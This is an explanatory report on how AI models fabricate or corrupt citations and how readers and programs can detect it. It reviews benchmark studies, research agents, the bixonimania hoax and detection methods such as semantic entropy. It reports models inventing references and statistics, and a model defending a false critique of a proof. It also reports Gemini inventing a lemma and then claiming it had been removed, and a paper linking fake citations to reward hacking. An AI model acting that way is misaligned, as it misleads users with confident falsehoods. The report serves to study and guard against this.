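Many scientists store their references in BibTeX, a plain-text format with a separate line for each field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were famous papers from 2010 to 2022, others had hardly any citations, and the rest appeared in 2025 or 2026. Each model received the title and first author of each paper and had to produce the BibTeX entry. This is easier than finding references on a topic, because the user has already named a paper that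 exists.

A field counted as correct if it matched any citable version of the paper, so a model could cite either the preprint or the journal article. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field.

| Field | All papers | Famous papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 91.1% | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| First author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
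| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The score for authors overstates the model's accuracy because the prompt included the first author's name. When the researchers required every surname to match, accuracy fell to about 80%. Most of the title errors are small differences in formatting, so the score for titles understates accuracy.

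Outright invention was rare, since 1.8% of the fields contained something with no identifiable source, while 10.1% were missing. Of the 1,372 entries with at least one error, about two thirds had only one or two faulty fields, and 14 took most of their details from a different paper. Most of the failures were therefore incomplete or corrupted references to the right work.

Rao and Callison-Burch believe that a model often finds the right page and then writes the details from memory instead of copying them. This would explain why accuracy is so much higher for famous papers. However, they acknowledge in a footnote that the companies' search tools don't show where a detail came from. Databases also take time to list new work, which could lower accuracy for recent papers. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory cannot explain that difference,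 because both years are after the model's stated training cutoff of October 2024.

The search tool probably also matters. Gemini's accuracy was 9.7 percentage points lower on recent papers than on famous ones, while Claude's was 38.7 points lower. Gemini was also the most accurate model overall, although it typically consulted eight sources per entry and GPT-5 consulted fifty.

The researchers then tested a correction step. They wrote a program called clibib that takes a DOI or web address and fetches the record the publisher deposited, so no model writes any part of it. In one version of the test, GPT-5 and Claude could use clibib while they searched. This raised their share of correct fields from 80.9% to 85.3%, but they got 4.8% of the previously correct fields wrong.

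In the other version, each model wrote its entry with web search as before. A program then fetched the clibib record, checked that it had roughly the right title, and asked the model to revise the entry using that record. Across the three models, the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. In revising, the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

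The paper concludes that models do better when they search first and revise afterwards. That may be right, but the comparison seems to favour that method because the program apparently took a paper's DOI or address from the researchers' own list, which an ordinary user would not have. With the other method, the model had to find the DOI or address itself.

A lookup usually cannot repair a citation when the model has identified the wrong paper. In the first version, clibib corrected 49.2% of missing fields but only 14.9% of fields taken from a different work. It also found no record in 14.7% of its lookups of recent papers, the group for which the models needed the most help.

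### A search engine with its own library

The research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington built OpenScholar, a free system that searches its own collection of papers to summarise scientific research. Ai2's announcement, *Now in Nature* (2026), describes a library of 45 million open-access papers and an index of passages from their full text. The system finds and ranks relevant passages, and a model trained for scientific summaries writes an answer that cites them. Because each passage comes from a known paper, the model has little need to recall references.

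Akari Asai and colleagues published their evaluation of OpenScholar in *Nature* in February 2026. Without retrieval, models such as GPT-4 and Llama produced false citations 78 to 90% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. OpenScholar, which uses retrieval, cited sources as accurately as human experts did, according to University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). This contrast exaggerates what retrieval would add to a current model, because the best models in Topaz and colleagues' test fabricated only 10 to 13% of their references from memory.

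Sixteen scientists also compared OpenScholar's answers with those of subject experts, and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time. Nature Asia (2026) gives a range of about 50 to 70%, which covers more than one version of the system. These preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. Times Higher Education reports that OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 words in one version and 1,447 in another, compared with 424 for the experts' answers. The *Nature* article attributes the system's advantage mainly to the greater breadth and depth of information in its answers.

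A closed library also limits what a system can cite. OpenScholar could find the four-colour papers of 2026 if its library was up to date, since they are openly available. It would do less well in fields that publish mainly in subscription journals.

### Links that work and claims that fail

The main AI companies now offer a "deep research" mode, in which a program runs many searches and writes a long report with links. Researchers call such a program a research agent. The simplest way to test its references is to check whether the links work.

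Rao and colleagues applied this test to two research agents and eight models with ordinary web search, most of them from 2024 and 2025. When an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they counted failed addresses without one as hallucinated. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed, and 3% to 13% were counted as hallucinated. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so some of the "hallucinated" pages may have been real.

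Together, the two agents had a higher share of hallucinated addresses than the eight simpler systems, 10.7% against 4.8%. Google's agent, at 13.3%, accounts for the entire difference. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than all but two of the simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though nobody outside the company can confirm this.

Dead links are fairly easy to remove. Giving GPT-5.1 a tool that tests web addresses reduced the share of dead links in its answers from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool checks only that a page exists, so the model could pass the check with a working page that does not support the claim.

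*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether cited pages supported the claims. The researchers, who work for the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models act as research agents on questions that required several sources. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. Another model judged the last two.

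For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject. But the share of pages that supported the claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages could easily conclude that the report is sound.

The researchers also varied how many times the agent could use its tools, mainly to search and open pages. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

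| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline in citation quality with longer searches to information overload, saying that a model with more pages to combine more often attaches a fact to the wrong one. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

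The absolute figures are probably too pessimistic. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, some of which it may not have been meant to support. Uncertain verdicts from the judge also counted as failures. But the same rules applied to every model, so they are less likely to explain the differences between models.

Hirsch and colleagues investigated where such errors begin in three open-source research agents, each of which divides the work among several models. One model condenses the search results, a second writes notes on them, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each model's sentences with the material it had received, which let them separate a model's own mistakes from those it had passed on.

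Summaries of a single document were the most reliable part of the process. In a system called MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in such summaries had a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, which summarises all the results of a search together, the rate was 62.0%, and it rose to 70.8% in the notes. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not be the only cause of the difference. But the pattern agrees with PwC's finding that errors increase as a model combines more pages.

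The orchestrator introduced most of the errors in the final reports (84.7% in AI-Q). About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. The rest were citation errors, such as a missing reference or a claim based on an uncited note. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, 95% of the errors in the final report were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that did not contain them.

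TrajectoryKit's sources supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation, yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality. A reader who judged the two by their writing would not see the difference in citation support.

These results come from 20 questions, and the automatic method agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Hirsch and colleagues also told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information. On a larger set of 50 questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the improvement is promising but not certain.

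### A real paper and a false account of it

A model can also misrepresent the one document a user asks about. In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, Karagila describes testing the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 on a paper he wrote with two other set theorists, Moti Gitik and Yair Hayut, which a journal had accepted. He gave ChatGPT the paper's address and asked where the mistake was in one of the proofs. As far as he and the journal knew, the proof had no mistake.

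The proof concerns measurable cardinals, which are extremely large infinite numbers, and the Mitchell order, which ranks them by strength. ChatGPT replied that one step relied on K, a model of set theory in which the smallest inaccessible cardinal would also be the smallest measurable one. The proof contains no such step, and it could not, because K satisfies the standard axioms of set theory, under which those two cardinals are always different.

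When Karagila pointed out that the proof worked differently, ChatGPT agreed but said the mistake was in another step. It now claimed that the authors had not shown that their cardinal κ ranked high enough in the Mitchell order. To defend this, it had to deny a basic fact about that order: if a normal measure on κ concentrates on smaller cardinals of order at least α, then the order of κ is greater than α. Karagila cited definitions and theorems, but ChatGPT kept to its position until he had used up his free allowance.

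On another day, he asked ChatGPT in a new conversation to analyse the proof, without suggesting that anything was wrong. This time it answered that the proof seemed to hold up. A few conversations cannot show how much the wording contributed, but the result agrees with the studies of presuppositions described earlier.

Google's Gemini made a different error. In its "Pro" mode, it claimed that Lemma 3.2 of the paper contained a mistake, but the paper has no Lemma 3.2. When Karagila pointed this out, Gemini replied that the authors had removed the lemma in a revision. It later withdrew its objection to the proof he had asked about.

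Karagila notes that the earlier results ChatGPT mentioned were real, so checking its references would have found no problem. Only someone who understood the proof could have rejected the criticism. He was unusually qualified to do so, and he worries about readers who lack that understanding.

### When the source itself is false

All the tests so far treat the source as correct and check whether the answer agrees with it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that checks the entire chain, from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

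Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested the last part of that chain with an invented disease. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", a condition in which looking at screens supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the experiment, drawing on a report in *Nature*.

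The team left plenty of clues that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The team credited funding to the Galactic Triad, thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and said outright in at least one paper that all of it was made up.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had only described discoloured eyelids and mentioned blue light.

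Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how training data affects a model's answers. The short delay suggests search also played a part, at least for Copilot, which is built on a search engine. Developers usually take many months to train and release a model, but a search engine can list a new page within days.

By this report's definitions, bixonimania stopped being an invented fact once the team published it. After that, a model could cite a real preprint that contained the same claim as its answer. The link would have opened, the page would have been on the right subject, and a judge like PwC's would have passed the claim. Fabricated references that have entered scholarly databases cause a similar problem, because a search can return them as if they were real.

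According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers at a medical institute in India made the same mistake when they cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their article. They almost certainly did not read the preprints carefully.

The preprint server has since removed both papers, and bixonimania has its own Wikipedia article, so a search today should find evidence of the hoax along with the claim. A search for Jackson and Richmond's preprint on the four-colour theorem should likewise find Zeilberger's objections to it, but a model can take them into account only if its search returns them.

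## How a reader can check an answer by hand

A reader can look for objections to a source that a model may have missed. Most of the checking takes patience rather than expertise. The quickest checks come first because they can make the slower ones unnecessary.

### Question the assumption, then split the answer

A reader can first check the question's assumptions, since an answer based on a false assumption can mislead even if its references are real. One way is to reword the question so that "no" would be a natural reply, as in "Has anything about the four-colour theorem changed?" An encyclopedia article will give the same statement that Appel and Haken proved in 1976, so the "Yes" at the start of the sample answer is wrong. The reader can then look for new proofs and methods instead of a new theorem.

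The reader next splits the answer into claims that a single source could confirm or refute. According to the sample answer, in 2022 Jackson and Richmond published the first proof that needs no computer. This sentence contains at least three claims: they released a paper in 2022, the paper contains a valid proof, and nobody had found such a proof before. Someone who looks up the two names confirms only the first claim, but may think they have confirmed the whole sentence.

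Specific, recent and obscure claims are worth checking before famous ones, which are more often right. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes a project in which chemistry students wrote essays with chatbots and then checked the references. References to well-known journals, such as the *Nature* family, were more likely to be accurate than references to specialised chemistry journals. In the sample answer, a reader would therefore start with the 2024 article in a specialised mathematics journal.

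### Search for the exact title

A reader can check a reference by searching for the paper's full title in quotation marks. Without them, a search engine shows pages on the same subject, and there are so many about the four-colour theorem, for example, that an invented title can look familiar. If the exact search finds nothing, the reader can try again without the quotation marks in case the reference has a word wrong.

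A search for "A computer-free discharging proof of the four-colour theorem" should find nothing except pages that quote the sample answer. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of papers from computational linguistics conferences, treats a search as failed if it finds only text that cites the work.

Linardon and colleagues' procedure is a good one to copy if a first search fails. They searched Google Scholar for the full list of authors and then for the full title. They repeated this in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, a catalogue of library holdings. Finally, they went through the journal's volume and issue and searched the publisher's website. Searching by author can reveal a real article whose title the model has changed.

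PubMed covers medicine, so other tools suit mathematics better. The table gives what a reader should expect from each.

| Tool | Contents | The invented 2024 article | Jackson and Richmond's preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, free to read | No match, though authors need not post there | The full text and the date of each version |
| Crossref | Details that publishers deposit when they register DOIs | Only articles with similar titles | No match, because arXiv registers DOIs with a different agency |
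| zbMATH Open | A free index of mathematical literature, with reviews | No match | No journal version |
| MathSciNet | A similar index, for subscribers | No match | No journal version |

Crossref's search page lists the closest titles it has, so a page full of results does not mean that the article exists. The journal's contents list gives a clearer answer. The reference names the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series B* and the year 2024, but the article is not in the publisher's online list of everything the journal published that year.

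### Follow the DOI and compare the details

The sample answer gives no DOI, but that alone is weak evidence that the citation is invented. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) collected 1,036 genuine references in *HALLMARK*, nearly all to papers from major AI conferences, and only 46% had a DOI.

If a reference has a DOI, a reader can enter it on the DOI Foundation's website and check whether the page that opens is for the cited work. A page often opens even when the reference is fabricated. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which 34 of GPT-5.2's 135 citations were fabricated. Seven of the 34 had an arXiv number that did not exist, and the other 27 combined a real number with an invented attribution. One of those real numbers, given for a 2011 paper by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, led to unrelated work in bioinformatics.

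A DOI in an answer can also belong to a different paper. *Ten simple rules to leverage large language models for getting grants* gives two examples from asking ChatGPT for the sources of its advice on grant writing. The free version invented a reference whose DOI led to an article on the development of a worm. The paid version named a real article on grant writing but gave it the DOI of a paper about brain cells.

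A reader can compare a reference's title, authors, year and venue with those on the work's own page. Many readers will stop once the title matches, but a faulty reference can have the right title. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) studied 423 faulty references from real use and traced 252 of them to a unique work. In 185 of these only the authors were wrong, and in another 15 only publication details such as the year or journal. A reader who checked only titles would have accepted those 200, or 47% of the 423.

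Some differences are harmless, such as when an article appears online in December and in print the following year, or when a preprint later moves to a journal. *HalluCitation Matters* calls a reference hallucinated only if no matching paper exists, or if a similar paper exists but at least two key details disagree with every reliable source. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to accuse an author of inventing a reference, but anyone who plans to cite the work should correct every error. A list will usually contain some errors, since Bernstein and colleagues found that only 8% of their questions to ChatGPT-5 produced a list in which every reference was completely correct.

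A reader can copy the correct details from the publisher's page, but it is safer not to have a chat model tidy them up afterwards. Science News Explores' *Don’t trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn* describes an experiment in which a researcher named DeLuca gave a chatbot real references and asked it only to format them, and the chatbot added false details.

If a reference is wrong, Tong and colleagues recommend replacing it only when the evidence points to one particular work, because a merely plausible replacement can introduce another false claim.

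### Open the work and find the passage

A reference can pass all these checks and still not support the claim it is cited for. *Citation integrity in the AI era*, which proposes a checking procedure for medical journals, lists cases where the cited article studies different patients, contradicts the claim or supports only a weaker version of it. In the Michigan project, 58% of the references that students confirmed as genuine were relevant to their essays.

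A reader can check a claim by opening the cited work and searching for the number or name. The sample answer credits Robertson's team with a proof that uses 663 configurations. In the abstract of their 1997 article, the team say only that their proof is simpler than Appel and Haken's, so the reader has to search the full text, which gives 633. To check the claim that Gonthier used Lean, the reader can open his article about the proof, in which he describes Coq. The dates also contradict the claim, because Lean's developers started the project in 2013, eight years after Gonthier's proof.

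This step cannot settle the claim about Jackson and Richmond, because their preprint makes the same claim. The reader has to find out what other mathematicians concluded.

### Look for independent confirmation

If a claim would have been big news, many sources should mention it. A proof of the four-colour theorem with only 17 cases and no computer would be one of the most celebrated results in combinatorics for decades. Encyclopedias and science magazines would have reported it, and later papers on the theorem would cite it. But the specialists who published the faster colouring method in October 2026 wrote that all correct proofs use computers. Their statement counts against both the invented article and the claim about Jackson and Richmond.

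A reader can also catch the outdated claim that quadratic time is the best known by limiting a search to the past year. A theorem about detached territories would likewise have forced publishers to rewrite textbooks, but a reader can refute the claim that one exists faster by drawing the map with five countries.

Several websites count as one source if they all copied the same press release or, as with bixonimania, the same false preprint. A better source is someone who had reason to look for mistakes, such as a reviewer or a mathematician who tried to build on the result. Searching for the paper's title with "comments", "error" or "withdrawn" can help a reader find critics.

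### What a failed search proves

The value of a failed search depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the work existed. Suppose that a reader initially gives a work a probability p of being real, and that the search would find a real work with probability c. If the search never finds works that don't exist, the probability after a failure is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

Suppose the probability p that a cited work exists is 0.5 before the search, and c is the probability that the search would find the work if it existed. For a recent article in a leading journal whose contents are all online, c might be 0.99, and a failed search lowers the probability that the article exists to about 1%. For a chapter in a German book from the 1930s, c might be 0.3, and a failed search lowers the probability only to 41%. These values of c are guesses, but they show why a failed search is much stronger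 evidence against the article than against the chapter.

Databases are least complete for books, old papers and works in languages other than English. A catalogue may list a book without its chapters, or give a translated title, so searching other databases can help. The reviewers in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* searched PubMed, Crossref and Google Scholar, then CNKI, a large Chinese database. For an old book, a librarian may be more useful than another search engine.

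Even recent papers in English are often missing from a given database. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 look up references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. It tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no match, and it rejected 48% of the real references. A person who searches only one database can make the same mistake.

Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking program. It marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some appeared in the index under an earlier version of the title, and one title had lost a word, so that "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen".

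A search can also return a result for a paper that does not exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and labels them as citations. Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that real papers sometimes cite works that do not exist. An invented article can therefore get its own entry. A title counts as found only when the reader has reached a page from a publisher, library or archive that holds the work itself.

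### Why a convincing reference is weak evidence

A model formats real and invented references in the same way, so how a reference looks is not evidence that the work exists.

Zhao and colleagues looked through fabricated and unresolved references and found that the individual parts were believable and only their combination was wrong. The models attributed titles to well-known journals or conferences that had never published them, combined surnames common in the field into new teams, and closely paraphrased real titles.

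Precise detail can be just as misleading. *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) tested an early ChatGPT on 160 questions and found that 385 of the 450 references it gave did not exist. One of these named a real journal and a volume and issue from the right year, but the journal had published no such article. A model can generate an exact number as easily as a vague one, so the numbers 663 and 17 in the sample answer may be invented even though they sound as if someone had looked them up. Exact numbers still make a claim easier to check.

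The way developers train language models could make invented references more convincing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that a fabricated reference looks as well supported as a real one to any evaluator who does not check it, and that most training pipelines don't check because it costs too much. Training would then reward references that look right, whether or not they are real. The paper sets out experiments to test this hypothesis. Even if it turns out to be wrong, a reader loses nothing by ignoring an answer's confident tone and neat formatting.

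### Asking the same chat whether its source is real

The easiest check is to ask the model. Phil Davis (2023) describes an early attempt in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. He asked ChatGPT whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. It replied that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science had found 9% more citations for articles that people had tweeted about.

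Davis had studied the subject since graduate school and had never heard of this study. He searched for about 20 minutes without success, then asked an editor at *Science*, the association's journal, who did not know of it either. He asked ChatGPT for its source only after that. It replied with an apology, saying it could not find any such study.

The apology was correct, but ChatGPT had no web access at the time and could not have searched to confirm the mistake. When Davis asked how the mistake had happened, it attributed the mistake to training data that ended in 2021. This explanation was another piece of plausible text, since old data might explain why a model misses a new study but not why it invents one.

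A different user could easily have received the opposite answer. In a comment under the post, Natan Slifkin describes asking ChatGPT whether it had made up several papers he could not find, and getting the reply that it only ever cited real papers.

In 2025, Richard Murphy, an accounting professor, asked ChatGPT for articles from his blog, Tax Research UK, each with a web address. He reported on the blog that some of the titles didn't sound like his and that the three he checked did not exist. When he challenged ChatGPT, it replied that the articles did not exist and that it would verify every reference from then on, but such a reply does not change the model's parameters. Murphy only thought to question the list because he knew his own writing.

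In recent experiments, Kim and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of real and false references and asked them to identify the false ones without web search. The models caught between 48% and 92% of the false references but rejected between 5% and 70% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most, at 92%, and wrongly rejected 16% of the real references. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rejection rate for real references by 10 to 37 percentage points.

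Tong and colleagues ran a similar test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 3,356 references, of which 467, or 13.9%, were faulty. Without search, Luna caught only 120 of the faulty ones. Of the 3,182 references it approved, 347, or 10.9%, were faulty, so a reader could learn almost nothing from its approval. Luna may have done worse than Sonnet partly because the tests differ. Most of the false references in *HALLMARK* are artificial, while Tong and colleagues used real cases. In the ones they could trace, usually only the authors were wrong.

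Asking a model whether a paper exists is even less reliable for recent papers. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of the genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Someone who asked such a model about *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*, from October 2026, could well get the answer that it does not exist.

Web search helps in checking references. *CiteCheck* tested how well three models could sort physics references into correct, slightly wrong and fabricated. With search, accuracy rose from 65% to 74% for GPT-5.4, from 70% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 56% to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the most accurate model still misjudged about one reference in five, and slightly wrong references were the hardest to recognise.

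A system built for the purpose can be better at declining to cite papers that don't exist. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research assistant with live web search on 100 nonexistent papers. The assistant declined to cite 98 of them when using one version of the open model Qwen, and all 100 when using another. But the test included no real papers, so a program that always declined would also have scored 100%.

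These experiments presented references for checking outside the chat where they were invented. In the original chat, the model's input also includes its earlier answer, which may make it more likely to defend that answer, or to apologise if the user sounds doubtful. Whatever the model replies, the reader still has to look the work up.

### How well people do it

In the Michigan project, a librarian told students that chatbots' references might be false and taught them how to confirm references in databases. Of the 456 references the chatbots supplied, 47% contained at least one false element, most often the year, issue or volume. Students often spent more than an hour checking references and working the chatbots' text into their own, but 49% of the final reports still contained fabricated references.

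That figure probably overstates how often students left in works that do not exist, because the project seems to have counted references with false details as fabricated. The result is still poor for people who had instructions, training and a reason to be careful. The library suggests that time pressure, overconfidence and lack of interest may be to blame, and these are at least as common outside a classroom.

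Experts also disagree when they check citations. In the hypospadias study, two reviewers independently sorted 157 citation records into five categories, including verifiable, partly verifiable and fabricated. They agreed on 80.9% before discussing the rest. Some disagreement is natural with five categories, but it means that one person's verdict on a difficult reference is worth checking.

Tay cites *GhostCite*'s survey of 97 researchers, in which 41.5% said they copied reference data in BibTeX format without checking it.

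A vague source is often harder to disprove than a detailed one. If an invented article comes with a named journal and year, a reader can rule it out in a few minutes by checking the journal's contents list. Davis's case took longer because ChatGPT gave only an organisation and a percentage, with no title, author or date.

### Prompts that make checking easier

Searching for missing source details takes a lot of time, so a reader should ask for them at the start. For each claim, the reader can request the source's title, a link and the supporting sentence, copied word for word. The reader can then open the link and search the page for the sentence, which takes seconds if the sentence is there. If it isn't, the claim needs another source.

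Asking a model for links or quotations does not make its answer true. Murphy asked for links and got invented ones. *Trust, truth and transparency*, which tested nine AI models on surgical information, found no hallucinated references from five of them, but some of the references the other models invented had addresses on reputable websites such as the Mayo Clinic's. Even a working link may lead to a page that does not support the claim, as the PwC researchers found with research agents. A model can also invent quotations, as ChatGPT did when Schmidt and Meir asked for abstracts.

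Short lists seem less likely to contain invented references. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of cardiology questions, no tool invented a reference when the list was limited to ten. With longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten, or 17%, all of them after the eleventh item. Nine came from one new and broad topic, which also had the longest list, so the study cannot show whether length or unfamiliarity was the cause. Either way, asking for five good sources instead of twenty leaves fewer to check.

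Giving the model an alternative to inventing also helps. The rules in *Paper Pilot* restrict citations to papers the user has supplied and require a visible placeholder wherever those papers do not cover a point. *Ten simple rules* recommends a standing instruction to avoid inventing sources and to acknowledge uncertainty, but still warns readers to check every fact.

The University of New Mexico's *Citation Test*, a classroom exercise, adds a follow-up prompt that asks the model to verify each citation and explain precisely how it did so. This is useful because a model with web access may search again. The model's explanation is weak evidence, for the same reason as the explanation Davis received. A list of the pages the model opened is more informative, if the chat product provides one.

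For the four-colour theorem, a better first prompt would be: "Has anything about the four-colour theorem changed since 2020? Search the web. Give at most five developments, each with a link and an exact supporting sentence, and say whether other mathematicians have accepted the result. If you can't find a source, leave the claim out." The question no longer presupposes that the theorem has changed, and the request about acceptance addresses the weakness in Jackson and Richmond's preprint.

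## Automatic detection of invented claims and references

A reader can check the references in a short answer by hand, but an editor with thousands of manuscripts needs a program. Some programs examine the model's behaviour, for instance by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Others look up each reference in bibliographic databases.

### Asking who wrote the paper

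*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect invented references by questioning a model repeatedly. It applies the advice that detectives should interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, which makes it easier to see whether the accounts agree. A program takes a title that a model has produced and asks the same model, in three separate sessions, who wrote the work, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The model then rates the overlap between the lists of authors from 0 to 100, and the program averages the ratings. A low average suggests that the title is invented.

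For the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", for example, one answer lists Mark Braverman and three others as authors, while another lists Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, with no names in common.

To test the method, Agrawal and colleagues had each model produce five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as real if a Bing search found the exact phrase. Four computer scientists checked 100 of these labels for GPT-4, and each agreed with at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles.

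Such detectors are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen invented title as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. With GPT-4, the question about authors scored 0.878. Asking ten times whether the paper existed and counting the yeses did about as well, at 0.887. The question about authors worked better with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds of question worked best with every model.

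The method fails when an invented title suggests a particular author. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model might likewise credit the invented article on the four-colour theorem to Robertson's team every time. The method can also class a real but obscure paper as invented, since a model may know the title without having learnt who wrote it.

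### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed a similar test that works for facts as well as references. Their program asks a model the same question ten times and sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. The program then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simplest version, this *semantic entropy* is

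SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. A fuller version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to each answer, but the simple one performs about as well and needs only the text.

Suppose a program collects ten answers to the question "How many configurations does the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem use?" The answers below are made up for this example.

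| Answer | Times given | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 633 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 663 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1,482 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 1,834 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.09 |

The entropy is 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed. This indicates that the model is unsure, although its most common answer is right in this case.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can express one fact in many ways. If ten answers gave the number 633 in different words, an entropy calculated from the wording would be 2.30, while the semantic entropy would be 0. The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. The program put these in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty.

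Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The models dated from 2023 or earlier and had at most 70 billion parameters.

A paragraph takes more work to check because it contains several claims. The program splits the paragraph into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model give three new answers to each question. In a test on 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 little-known people, this detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. However, it requires many more answers. With two questions per claim, checking the ten claims in the sample answer about the four-colour theorem would take 60.

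### Errors that a model repeats

Both tests rely on invented details changing from one answer to the next. If the model had answered 663 all ten times, the entropy would be 0, the same as if it had answered 633 each time. A model may repeat an error because its training text repeats it, as with the credit for Cramer's rule, or because one wrong answer is much more likely than the others.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors compared with errors that vary. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, depending on the model and the questions, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The drop follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent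 errors have an entropy of about 0 and some correct answers vary a little.

More worryingly, every other kind of detector tested also did worse on self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones. The errors that remain in better models may therefore be harder to detect.

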